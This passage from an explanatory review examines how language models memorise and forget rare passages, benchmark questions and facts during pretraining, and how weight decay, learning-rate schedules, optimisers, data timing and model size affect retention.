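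They simulated one update at each of a series of public checkpoints, using 1,024 passages from the end of the training data with the chosen texts inserted. They did not analyse the models' actual training updates, so the results show what an occurrence of a chosen text would have done at that point in training.

| Class | Alignment with its own update | Alignment with updates from other data |
|---|---|---|
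| Recited: memorised, more than five occurrences | 0.3–0.4 | Negative from step 256, and falling until the end |
| Recollected: memorised, five or fewer occurrences | About 0.25 | Near zero for most of training |
| Controls: not memorised | About 0.18 | Near zero for most of training |

Under plain gradient descent with tiny steps, the update from training on a text would have an alignment of 1 with that text's gradient. Adam's rescaling turns the update away from that direction, but it did so less for the memorised texts than for the control texts. For a given sensitivity and update size, each occurrence of a memorised text therefore lowered its loss about twice as much as an occurrence of a control text.

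The second column shows that other data pushed against the texts that occurred often, while the memorised rare texts lay roughly at right angles to that push. This is surprising, because if other data simply overwrote rare texts, it should push hardest against them. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited texts need repetition because other training keeps damaging them, whereas recollected ones need little repair. Weight decay also pushed against the recited texts. The opposition was weaker in larger models, which agrees with the finding in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) that other text interferes less with a rare task as models grow.

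### Survivors and missing momentum

The recollected class contains only passages that the model had not forgotten. Suppose a model memorises ten rare passages during training and other data erases eight of them. The researchers could only have sampled the remaining two, which may have survived because other data happened not to disturb their directions. The eight erased passages would count as controls, along with many more rare texts that the model never memorised, so a near-zero average for the controls reveals little about the few texts that the model learned and then forgot.

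The recollected texts may also have been easy to predict from the start. The model's loss on them was already lower than on the controls by about step 1,000 of 143,000. If a text occurs five times at random points in the run, the chance that at least one occurrence falls within the first 1,000 steps is about 3%. Unless the counts missed near-copies, the model predicted most of these texts better than the controls before it had trained on them. Training on other documents may have erased them less because those documents partly supported the same predictions.

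Timing could produce a similar difference. If a text occurs only five times in the whole run, a checkpoint usually comes thousands of steps after its most recent occurrence, or before its first. If the text has already occurred, the rapid loss that Chang and colleagues saw in the first thousand steps would usually be over by the checkpoint. A text that occurs hundreds of times is much more likely to have occurred recently, and so to have produced a recent gain that training on other data can reduce.

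Even a slightly negative alignment can do harm, because the update from the rest of the batch is much larger than the update from one short text. If the batch's update were 100 times as large, an alignment of −0.003 would cancel the benefit of an occurrence with an alignment of 0.3.

The simulation also leaves out momentum, because Pythia's developers did not release the optimiser's running averages. In a real training step, most of the change to the model's weights comes from earlier batches. Averaging over several batches cancels some of their random differences, so a consistent tendency to make a text less likely could account for a larger share of the real update than of the simulated one. With 32 texts per class, a few unusual passages can shift an average. Eichin and colleagues also failed to reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that an earlier dataset listed as memorised, probably because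 of small numerical differences between computers.

### Damage in the lower layers

Both kinds of memorised text were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, which are closest to the input. The updates from training on these texts also aligned best there. Training on other data damaged the recited texts mainly in the first four layers. This would explain why the damage matters so much, since those texts depend most on the lower layers.

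To test whether they had found the right weights, Eichin and colleagues set those with the greatest estimated contribution to zero. In the 1-billion-weight model, setting as few as one in 50,000 of the weights outside the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) to zero stopped it from reproducing any of the memorised texts, with little effect on the controls. Most of these weights were in attention layers. After a single attention head in the first layer was disabled, the model could reproduce only six of the 64 memorised texts, but its loss on the controls also rose by about 0.25. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

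These tests are good evidence that the weights matter for word-for-word recall, but they do not test forgetting, because the researchers removed the weights instead of letting training on other data change them. If removing a head affects recall of nearly every memorised text, that head probably also supports copying in general and does not store each text separately.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that other documents overwrite rare facts. The repeated children's story and the recited passages both indicate that updates on other texts erode what a model has memorised. There is no comparable evidence that these updates consistently push the model away from rare facts, and Eichin and colleagues studied passages, not facts that a model might express in different words. A model could still lose a rare fact soon after seeing it, as later training corrects the side effects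 of learning it. Testing this would require measuring how real updates align with newly inserted facts, starting from the first step after each occurrence and including the facts that the model later forgets.

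## Which training choices speed up or slow down forgetting?

A model forgets a text faster when it trains on more new text afterwards and when weight decay is stronger. A higher learning rate makes the model learn more from each occurrence of a text, but also lets later text erase that gain sooner. Developers usually choose these settings, and the batch size, for reasons other than their effect on forgetting. Two sets of experiments that inserted chosen texts into pretraining show how much these choices matter.

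### Benchmark questions that stop helping

If questions from a public test leak into a model's training data, its score on that test may overstate its ability. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such leaks to see how long the advantage lasts. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and held out 10,000 that no model trained on. They inserted each of the others at random positions in web text 4, 12, 36 or 144 times (the paper's results list 32 instead of 36). They measured the advantage as the difference in accuracy between inserted and held-out questions.

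Some researchers measure training data in multiples of "Chinchilla", a unit named after a model with 70 billion weights that was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. One Chinchilla is about 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. For a model with 124 million weights, that is 2.5 billion tokens. Many developers train on much more data. OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times its Chinchilla amount, and Llama 3 70B on more than 10 times.

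In the 124-million-weight model, 12 occurrences raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the run lasted two Chinchillas, but produced no detectable gain when it lasted 15. In the longer run, the average gap between occurrences was about 3 billion tokens, up from about 400 million, and the model usually had much more training left after the last occurrence. The gain does not always shrink as runs get longer, since 12 occurrences raised accuracy by only about 15 points in a run of one Chinchilla.

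To study forgetting alone, the researchers inserted all the questions between the first and second Chinchilla (one Chinchilla is about 20 training tokens per model parameter), then continued training on clean text. The gap in loss between inserted and held-out questions peaked at the end of the insertions, then shrank. After one more Chinchilla, the model still did better on the inserted questions than on the held-out ones, regardless of how many times the inserted ones had occurred. After five, it did no better on questions that had occurred 144 times than on held-out questions.

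The clean text had to be new, because when the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens after the second Chinchilla, the gap in loss stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

They also took a checkpoint of OLMo-7B from step 300,000 and inserted four benchmarks into its training data, repeating each question four times. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 25,000 steps. By then the model was no longer measurably better than before the insertions on two of the benchmarks, and it kept a gain of about 2 points on the other two. These 25,000 steps cover about 105 billion tokens, or three quarters of the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model of this size.

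The questions may still have left a trace too small to change the model's answers. Bordt and colleagues also warn that models may forget random strings and other unique information faster or slower than they forget benchmark questions.

### How much of an old update survives weight decay?

AdamW's weight decay also shrinks whatever earlier updates contributed to the weights. With α for the learning rate, λ for the weight decay setting and *u* for the rescaled gradient, two steps from a starting weight w₀ give:

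w₂ = (1 − α₂λ)(1 − α₁λ)w₀ − (1 − α₂λ)α₁u₁ − α₂u₂

The first update, α₁u₁, has already shrunk by a factor of 1 − α₂λ. Every later step shrinks it again, so at step *T* the share of an update from step *s* that remains is:

share left = (1 − αₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − αₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − α_Tλ) ≈ exp(−λ × sum of the later learning rates)

Bordt and colleagues call this product the cumulative weight decay. It depends only on the learning-rate schedule and λ, so researchers can calculate it even for models they cannot afford to train.

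Wei and colleagues trained the Hubble models with λ at 0.1 and a learning rate that rose to 0.0004 during a short warm-up, then fell along a cosine curve to 0.00004. The rate averaged 0.00022 during the decline. The run on 100 billion tokens had 45,600 steps after the warm-up, so the exponent is 0.1 × 45,600 × 0.00022, or about 1. An update from the end of the warm-up keeps 37% of its size by the end of training. The run on 500 billion tokens had about 236,000 steps after the warm-up, so the exponent is 5.2 and only 0.6% remains.

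| When the update happens | Share left after the 100-billion-token run | Share left after the 500-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|
| End of warm-up | 37% | 0.6% |
| A quarter of the way through | 53% | 5% |
| Halfway through | 77% | 28% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 93% | 71% |

Bordt and colleagues made the same calculation for larger models. In OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training decay to almost nothing by the end. The updates from the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's training do too, if Meta used a λ of 0.1. The researchers infer that these models have probably forgotten the data from those stages.

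### Does a smaller update mean a weaker memory?

A model may retain what it learned from an update even after the update has decayed. OLMo-7B presumably learned much of its grammar in the first 40% of training, and it can still write grammatical English because later text kept reinforcing the same patterns. A fact that occurs only once gets no such reinforcement. Bordt and colleagues add that early data affects the course of training, so it can influence the final model even after its own updates have decayed.

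Language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network to a standard size. If all the weights feeding such a layer are halved, the layer's output stays the same. If this were true throughout a network, shrinking the weights could not by itself make the network forget anything. An old update would fade only as newer updates came to make up a larger share of each weight.

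Weight decay could still speed up forgetting in such a network because it shrinks the weights, and an update of a given size changes the direction of the weights more when they are small. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, cite earlier work showing that weight decay controls the size of this change, called the effective step size. Stronger decay would then speed up forgetting by making later updates more disruptive.

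Real networks are somewhat sensitive to the scale of their weights. Eichin and colleagues found that weight decay pushed against often-repeated texts in the Pythia models, which could not happen if shrinking all the weights slightly had no effect on the loss. This effect may not be specific to memory, because shrinking the last layer makes all predictions less confident, which raises the loss most on texts that the model predicts confidently.

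Bordt and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay by training the 124-million-parameter model further from the point just after the insertions, using four values of the weight decay parameter λ. The model forgot faster at higher values. They tracked forgetting over 120 steps at the highest value and over 62,500 steps at the usual value of 0.1. At every value, the gain on the inserted questions faded faster than the cumulative weight decay.

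In a separate run without weight decay, the model still forgot a great deal, though somewhat more slowly. A small but statistically significant gain remained after five further Chinchillas. Weight decay therefore contributes to forgetting but is not necessary for it. In the run that repeated the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stalled even though weight decay continued, which also supports this conclusion.

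Weight decay is also far too slow to explain the early losses that Chang and colleagues observed. Even at Hubble's peak learning rate, it removes only 4% of an update in 1,000 steps, whereas their fitted line for OLMo shows a new fact losing about 65% of its gain over the same number of steps. The models differ, but not by enough to account for this gap. Interference from new text probably causes most of the early loss, while weight decay matters more over tens of thousands of steps.

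Lowering weight decay (λ) to protect rare facts could make a model worse in other ways. Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay during pretraining reduced overfitting and made models better at learning new tasks later. For models trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, values of 0.5 to 1.0 gave the lowest loss on unseen text. With seven times as much data, the usual 0.1 gave the lowest loss, although 0.3 gave better results after fine-tuning. They did not test rare facts, so it is unclear how much knowledge of them models would lose at the higher values.

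### The same texts in a larger corpus

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of more training data on a wider range of texts by training each pair of Hubble models at two corpus sizes, 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. By their count, the larger corpus is about 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal size for the models with 1 billion weights and 3.7 times for those with 8 billion.

They first removed web documents that overlapped with the texts they planned to insert, so that the counts of 0 to 256 would be accurate. They then placed each text whole between two ordinary documents. The insertions totalled 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

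The 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when it trained on the larger corpus. On nearly every test, from book passages to benchmark questions, its score rose more slowly as the text appeared more often in training. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

The result is convincing, but the explanation is less certain because a longer run changes several things at once. For a text that occurs 16 times at random points, the average gap between occurrences grows from about 3,000 steps in the short run to 15,000 in the long one, and the average number of steps left after the last occurrence grows from about 2,800 to 14,000. Weight decay also has more time to act. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 occurrences in the smaller corpus should have the same effect as 80 in the larger one, but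 Hubble has no texts with 80 occurrences to test this.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the inserted texts affected one another, as canaries did in Schwarzschild and colleagues' study. They trained three smaller models, each with only one category of inserted text: copyrighted-style passages, personal information or test questions. The results closely matched those of the model trained on all three. This makes interference between categories unlikely but does not rule out effects between texts in the same category.

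Near-copies distorted the results on ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences with words left out, because many of its questions share their first sentence. Wei and colleagues had inserted some of these related questions into the training data different numbers of times, so models scored above 50% even on questions they had never trained on, compared with almost 0% for models without any insertions. They left ELLie out of their conclusions about dilution. Bordt and colleagues had avoided this problem by removing near-duplicates in advance. To check that this had worked, they tested a heavily contaminated model on held-out questions, and it scored 42.2%, compared with 41.9% for a clean model.

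For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, average loss showed a significant difference at 4 occurrences. The word-for-word test, in which the model receives 50 tokens and must reproduce the next 100, showed no significant difference until 16 occurrences.

A difference in average loss between groups of texts can be detected after far fewer occurrences than are needed to tell from loss whether the model has seen an individual text. In the model trained on 500 billion tokens, a randomly chosen passage that had occurred four times, taken from a little-read book, had a lower loss than an unseen passage in only 56% of comparisons. This rose to 73% at 16 occurrences and 99.6% at 64.

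### Early texts and late texts

Six further Hubble models, each with 1 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, show how timing matters. The inserted texts appeared only in the first or second half of training for two of the models, and only in one quarter for the other four. The number of occurrences stayed the same.

Wei and colleagues report that a model trained on the texts only in the first quarter of the run had not memorised them by the end. A model trained on them only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model that trained on them throughout the run. Checkpoints show that the early texts affected the model at first, but the effect faded once they stopped appearing in the training data.

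This also tests whether cumulative weight decay can predict forgetting. An update's direct contribution to the final weights is roughly its learning rate times the share left after weight decay. That is 0.00036 × 53%, or 0.00019, a quarter of the way through training, and 0.00004 × 100%, or 0.00004, at the end. By this calculation, a text from the quarter mark should leave nearly five times as strong a mark as one from the final steps. In the models, text from the final steps left the stronger mark, which again suggests that later text is the main cause of forgetting.

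Bordt and colleagues found a different pattern when occurrences fell at random points throughout training. Questions whose occurrences were concentrated early gained least, as expected, but those with the most evenly spread occurrences gained most, ahead of those concentrated late. The two results are compatible, because even when a question's random occurrences fall later than average, they are not confined to the last quarter. This suggests that spacing helps retention. *When to Review* (2026) applies the idea to continued training by repeating examples the model retains poorly.

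### Learning-rate schedules and the order of the data

A model can retain text from earlier in training better than the last text it saw. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured finished models' loss on their own training batches, in the original order. Lower loss on a batch indicates better retention. In one run, they cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps. The finished model did best on batches from before the cut, because later batches had barely changed its weights.

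They then trained ten models, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of each run. The model learned most from this text when it was placed where the retest loss was lowest. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, that point was shortly before the end of the run.

To predict the shape of the retest curve in advance, Bergsma and colleagues used the direct contribution described above, *c*, and the fraction of training completed, *t*:

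predicted loss = 1 − √c(t) × tᵐ

Both *c* and the loss are normalised so that 1 is the loss on a batch that left no trace. The exponent *m* comes from fitting the formula to small models. Predictions correlated with the measured curves at about 0.98. The factor tᵐ reduces the expected benefit of early batches more than weight decay alone would. The researchers attribute this to later training changing the loss surface around those batches. Each curve shows average loss on whole batches, so rare facts could follow a different pattern that the curves don't show.

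The formula may explain why ending training with practice problems in mathematics greatly improved Meta's Llama 3 8B on a related test but did not improve the 405-billion-weight model. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three steps, with the learning rate falling from 0.0000008 to zero, so the problems could hardly affect its weights.

Several newer studies examine warmup-stable-decay, a schedule in which the learning rate rises, stays at its peak for most of the run and then falls to zero (*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, 2026). The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares three schedules that reached nearly the same final loss. Using more curated text in the last 10% of training improved benchmark scores under warmup-stable-decay but slightly lowered them under a cosine schedule, perhaps because the cosine schedule's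 learning rate was already too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) finds that changing only the learning-rate schedule can reverse which data order works best. It recommends lowering the rate only after the most important data has been introduced. The model then learns that data while the rate is high and is less likely to overwrite it as the rate falls.

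A low learning rate may also make repeated text easier to memorise. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied when the rate began to fall and how often high-quality text was repeated. Loss on unseen text started to rise after fewer repetitions when the rate began to fall earlier, and a constant rate allowed the most repetitions. The paper suggests that models fit repeated text more closely at low rates, but this experiment measured loss on unseen text, not memorisation.

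Late text is not retained best under every learning-rate schedule. In the OLMo 2 run that Banaei and colleagues studied, early and late documents left almost equal traces. The learning rate in that run fell to zero, whereas Hubble's stopped at a tenth of its peak, so Hubble's late texts could change the model more.

The learning rate has a clearer effect when the data changes abruptly. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models on English until they reached a set loss, then on Spanish. The models forgot less English when the learning rate was high in the first stage and low in the second. The length of pretraining also matters, as *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned from later pretraining checkpoints lost more of their performance on other tasks.

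### Optimisers that average gradients for longer

With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, half the weight in the average of past gradients belongs to about the last six steps. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, added a second average with a setting of 0.9999, in which half the weight covers about the last 6,900 steps. The update adds the two together, counting the slow average 5 to 10 times as heavily:

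update ∝ (fast average + 5 to 10 × slow average) / √v

The division by √v is unchanged from AdamW. Simply raising AdamW's momentum setting did not help, because the optimiser then responded too slowly to recent gradients.

In one experiment, models trained with the AdamW optimiser forgot a batch of training data faster than models trained with AdEMAMix. Researchers first trained models without the batch. They then resumed training from various checkpoints, inserted the batch at a chosen step and tracked how much this changed the loss on it. With AdamW, the loss fell sharply and soon rose again. With AdEMAMix, it fell less abruptly and rose more slowly, and the batch had a larger effect on the final model. With both optimisers, models retained batches inserted later in training better than early ones.

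The slow average keeps applying a batch's gradient in tiny amounts for thousands of steps. This accounts for part of the improvement because it partly offsets the forgetting caused by other updates. The effect resembles a series of weak repetitions of the batch, except that the optimiser does not recalculate the gradient as the model changes.

The evidence comes from the average loss on a single batch, in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. The method also needs long runs, and Pagliardini and colleagues warn that it may adapt slowly when the data changes suddenly. It did make training more efficient. A model with 1.3 billion weights trained with it on 101 billion tokens performed about as well as one trained with AdamW on 197 billion.

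The newer optimiser Muon may also help with rare facts. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compared Muon with Adam on questions about facts with very unequal frequencies. Muon matched Adam on common facts and learned rare ones much faster. Most of the benefit came from using Muon on the feed-forward layers and on the attention weights that carry information between tokens. Using it only on the weights that determine where attention goes helped little. The experiment measured overall learning, so Muon's advantage could come from larger gains each time a fact appears, slower forgetting between appearances, or both.

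## Why do larger models keep rare material that smaller ones lose?

Larger models have room for rarely useful features, and training on common material disturbs those features less. *Why Larger Models Learn More* derives both effects in a small linear network, then tests for them in OLMo models. Other researchers attribute the same advantage to the number of bits a model's weights can store.

A smaller model might simply need more training to catch up, but a standard formula for loss suggests otherwise:

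loss = L₀ + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. More data shrinks only the last term. With the paper's quoted exponents (0.46 for size and 0.51 for data), a model just over four times as large as another, trained on the best amount of data for its computing budget, reaches a lower loss than the smaller model would with unlimited data. The formula may not hold at that extreme, so the researchers treat it only as motivation.

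### Common features come first

The linear network learns several tasks at once. It has one shared layer of N units, where N is the network's width, followed by a separate output for each task. Each task depends on a set of features, and a feature's strength is how much of the task's answer depends on it. The researchers prove that a network of width N reaches its lowest loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility:

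utility = task frequency × feature strength

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each has five features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25.

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.050 |
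| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 uses all its units for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. Its fourth unit captures 4% of the common task's signal, although it could have captured 68% of the rare task's. A network of width 5 learns the rare task's first feature. A network of width 4 would learn it too if the rare task's share of the data rose from 5% to 6%, because the feature would then have a utility of 0.060, compared with 0.059 for the fourth common feature.

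The researchers trained networks of different widths on 32 tasks, and the loss on each task closely matched this ranking. Training ten times longer, for 1 million steps, did not help the networks learn the tasks they had failed to learn. Frequency alone did not determine the order, since a common task made up of many weak features could rank below a rarer but simpler one.

### Why common tasks stop getting in the way

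The ranking describes the result of training, but it doesn't explain how a network can build up a rare feature when nearly every update comes from other material.

Suppose a batch from the rare task tilts one unit away from the weakest common feature and towards the first rare one, by an angle θ. The average loss then changes by:

change in loss = (utility of the weakest common feature − utility of the rare feature) × sin²θ

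At width 4 the difference is 0.059 − 0.050 = 0.009, so the tilt raises the average loss and further training reverses it. At width 5 the weakest common feature has a utility of only 0.038, so the tilt lowers the loss and tends to grow.

But between occurrences, the network trains only on the common task, which can pull the unit back. In a version with a single unit and two equally strong tasks, about (1 − 2η)ᴳ of a small tilt remains after *G* steps on the common task, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, 82% of the tilt remains after 100 steps but only 14% after 1,000.

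This pull weakens as the network learns the common task. The researchers prove that:

size of the common-task gradient ≤ 2√(highest common utility × common signal not yet learned)

In the example, the limit is 0.88 when the network has learned the two strongest common features, 0.38 when it has learned four, and zero when it has learned all five. At width 5, the only unit available for the fifth common feature is the one that holds the rare feature, so a long gap can erase the rare feature. At width 6, the network has room for both. Once it has learned all five common features, batches from the common task leave no error to correct, and the rare feature can survive a gap of any length.

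Real text never becomes fully predictable, so its gradients do not disappear like this. The theory also assumes that different tasks share no features. It shows how extra width can protect what a model learns from rare material, but not how much protection a language model gets.

### Equal totals, longer gaps

To test retention separately from frequency, the researchers withheld a rare task from the linear network for 64 to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the total number of examples stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch and lost it before the next one, while wide networks retained enough for their learning to accumulate. Longer gaps reduced how much of the task the networks had learned by the end at every width, but much more in narrow networks.

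They then trained OLMo models with nominal sizes of 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with an artificial task mixed in. They gave 100 arbitrary words a hidden order. After each pair of words, the model had to predict one of two labels, depending on which word came first in that order. A second task used arbitrary words to stand for numbers in modular addition, where totals wrap around after 99.

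When the comparison task was fairly frequent, models with equal loss on ordinary text also had similar loss on the task, whatever their size. When it appeared only about once per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving. Larger models also did better on pairs held out of training, so they had learned the order and not just the examples.

Spacing mattered here too, as one example in every batch gave a lower loss on the task than 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Forgetting may not explain all of this. Adam limits how far the weights move in one step, so a hundred examples in a single batch may teach the model less than a hundred separate updates, even if the model forgets nothing afterwards. The rise and fall between batches is more direct evidence of forgetting.

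The researchers also measured how much the gradient from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that would most improve the comparison task, using the neurons most involved in that task. The overlap was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million weights and about zero (± 0.02) in the model with 1 billion. They interpret this as less gradient interference in the larger model.

The small model's average only weakly supports that reading. A positive overlap means that an update on ordinary text lowers the loss on the task, so an average of 0.10 suggests that these updates help. The large swings from batch to batch are better evidence, since they could drown out the signal from a few rare examples. But random directions overlap less in a space with more dimensions, and the larger model's layers are more than ten times as wide. Some of the drop in these swings could therefore come from the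 larger model's width rather than from how well it has learned the common material.

These tests also involve learning rules rather than isolated facts. Each example of the comparison task helps the model with the others, whereas learning where Peder Aune grew up does not help it learn about Maren Tolvik. Even at one example per batch, the model trained on about 50,000 examples over the full run, far more than the handful of occurrences typical of the long tail. The tests did not cover extremely rare tasks or models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size.

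### A rule that small models learn and then lose

A small model can lose a rule even while examples of it keep appearing in the training text. Li and Sreedhar (*Natural Ungrokking*, 2026) trained models with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether they continued "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". In one run, the model chose "she" after a girl's name in 94% of test cases by step 925, but in almost none by the end of training at step 4,400. It still chose "he" after a boy's name. A general preference for "he", which is more common in the text, had overridden the rule.

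Pythia's checkpoints showed the same rise and fall in accuracy. The fall was larger in smaller models and had disappeared by 410 million parameters. This fits the idea that common patterns displace rare ones when a model has little capacity.

But a ranking by utility does not explain all of Li and Sreedhar's findings. Models trained on children's stories, where supporting sentences are frequent, kept the rule. When the researchers added such sentences to the web text, at up to three times their density in the stories, no model recovered the rule in a way that passed their checks. The added evidence should have been enough if frequency and strength alone decided what a model keeps.

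### How much can a weight store?

A simpler explanation is that a model with more weights can hold more information. Storing which of 200 equally likely towns a person was born in takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models only on invented biographies, each containing about 48 bits of information besides the person's name. They then used the models' loss on the names and details to calculate how much the models had stored.

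Models with 1 million to 500 million weights stored about 2 bits per weight when each person's details occurred 1,000 times in the training data, and about 1 bit per weight when they occurred 100 times. A model with a billion weights could therefore hold the details of roughly 40 million people at the higher rate and 20 million at the lower. After some fine-tuning, the models could also use most of this knowledge to answer questions, so the figures reflect more than recitation.

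Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. They measured how many bits using the model saved when encoding the strings. As they added strings, the total saving rose to about 3.6 bits per weight, then levelled off. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

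Other set-ups give lower figures. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) used random binary sequences of very unequal frequency in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels.

| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 occurrences each | About 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 occurrences each | About 2 |
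| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | About 3.6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | 0.5–1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.8 |

All four studies found that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but the measured capacity per weight depends on the material, how often it is repeated and what counts as stored.

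Even the highest figure implies little capacity relative to the size of a modern training set. A model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.2 bits per 100 tokens if it trains on 15 trillion tokens. Raising the probability of Tolvik's home town from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty takes about 13 bits. A model therefore cannot keep every rare detail, whatever the order or timing of its training data.

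Morris and colleagues found the same effect in real text. When they trained models on more text without duplicates, the models memorised less about each passage. With enough text, the models could complete training passages no more often than unseen ones.

### Sudden thresholds in mixed data

Recall of rare facts can jump abruptly as models get larger, whereas it would grow roughly in proportion to model size if storage were all that mattered. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text. At a fixed mixture, small models recalled almost nothing about the people, while models above a certain size recalled most of their details.

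The share of biographies in the mixture had a similar threshold. A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had an accuracy near zero when biographies made up 30% of the tokens and about 80% when they made up 40%. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. With 320,000 biographies making up 20% of the tokens, a model with 70 million weights still recalled almost nothing after each biography had occurred about 3,000 times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, which had no web text, 1,000 occurrences were enough to fill the model to capacity.

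By a simple count, the models had enough space for all the biographies. At 48 bits each, 1.28 million biographies need about 61 million bits, and a model with 410 million weights could hold 820 million at 2 bits per weight. Gu and colleagues argue that a well-trained model allocates its limited capacity as if solving a knapsack problem, storing whatever lowers the average loss most. It would therefore store a fact only if that lowered the loss more than using the same space for patterns in web text.

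Larger models have already captured the most valuable web patterns, so the next one is worth less to them. If loss on web text falls with capacity *M* in proportion to M⁻ᵅ, a fact's frequency must exceed a threshold that shrinks as the model grows:

threshold frequency ∝ 1/Mᵅ⁺¹

To check this, the researchers varied how often each of 10,000 people appeared in the training data and found the rarest group that each model still recalled well. The frequency of that group scaled as model size to the power of −1.15, close to the −1.28 they had predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models showed a similar pattern on real facts, though the researchers had to use Wikipedia page views in place of true frequencies.

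The theory also implies that a model can learn more facts when it is trained on fewer. Removing half of the 1.28 million people from the biographies, while keeping the biographies' share of the tokens the same, made each remaining person appear twice as often. Accuracy across all 1.28 million people rose from near zero to 37%. Keeping 56% of the people gave 40% accuracy, but keeping 62.5% gave almost zero.

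This ranking is essentially the linear network's utility ranking, applied to arbitrary facts instead of rules. The pattern in the OLMo experiments is therefore less likely to depend on the model having a rule to learn.

### Separating storage from interference

Both explanations predict that larger models will know more rare facts and that, below some frequency, longer training will not help. They differ on other changes to training:

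| Change | If only storage matters | If only interference matters |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of occurrences, but further apart | No effect | The model retains less |
| Extra text that the model cannot memorise | No effect | The model retains less |
| New material when the model has space to spare | No forgetting | Forgetting, unless old material is mixed in |
| Old material mixed in when the model is full | Old and new still compete | Little forgetting |

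The spacing experiments favour the interference explanation, subject to the reservation about Adam. Bordt and colleagues found that benchmark questions helped most when their occurrences were evenly spread, which also favours interference.

Allen-Zhu and Li's tests with filler text, which used facts, bear on the second prediction. Seven eighths of the tokens described people drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared. The model could learn almost nothing about them, so they should have taken up little storage. Yet after 100 occurrences of each useful biography, the model had stored only about a twentieth as much about the useful people as it did without the filler.

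When the filler instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, the model lost nothing. Both kinds of filler took up the same share of the data, so dilution cannot explain the difference. The repeated biographies probably soon became predictable and stopped producing strong gradients, much as common tasks do in the linear network. The random biographies could not become predictable, so they probably kept producing strong gradients.

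Adding a special token at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. Without the token, the model may have learned that most names don't help predict the answer, and so failed to use the ones that did. If so, the other text still caused harm, but in a more specific way than by generally degrading the model's weights. The filler also had the same format as the useful biographies, which probably made it more harmful than ordinary web text would be.

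*Forgetting in Language Models* gives evidence on the last two predictions, though from fine-tuning and not from within one pretraining run. In another version of the English-then-Spanish experiment described earlier, the researchers penalised changes to the models' predictions on text they had generated themselves. With a strong enough penalty, a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. It forgot a great deal when the penalty was weak, so spare capacity alone had not protected it. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could not learn Spanish without losing some English, however strong the penalty.

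Interference makes a model forget material it has the capacity to keep. Limited storage also causes some forgetting, which no amount of rehearsal can prevent. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but rehearsing old material reduced forgetting more than greater size did.

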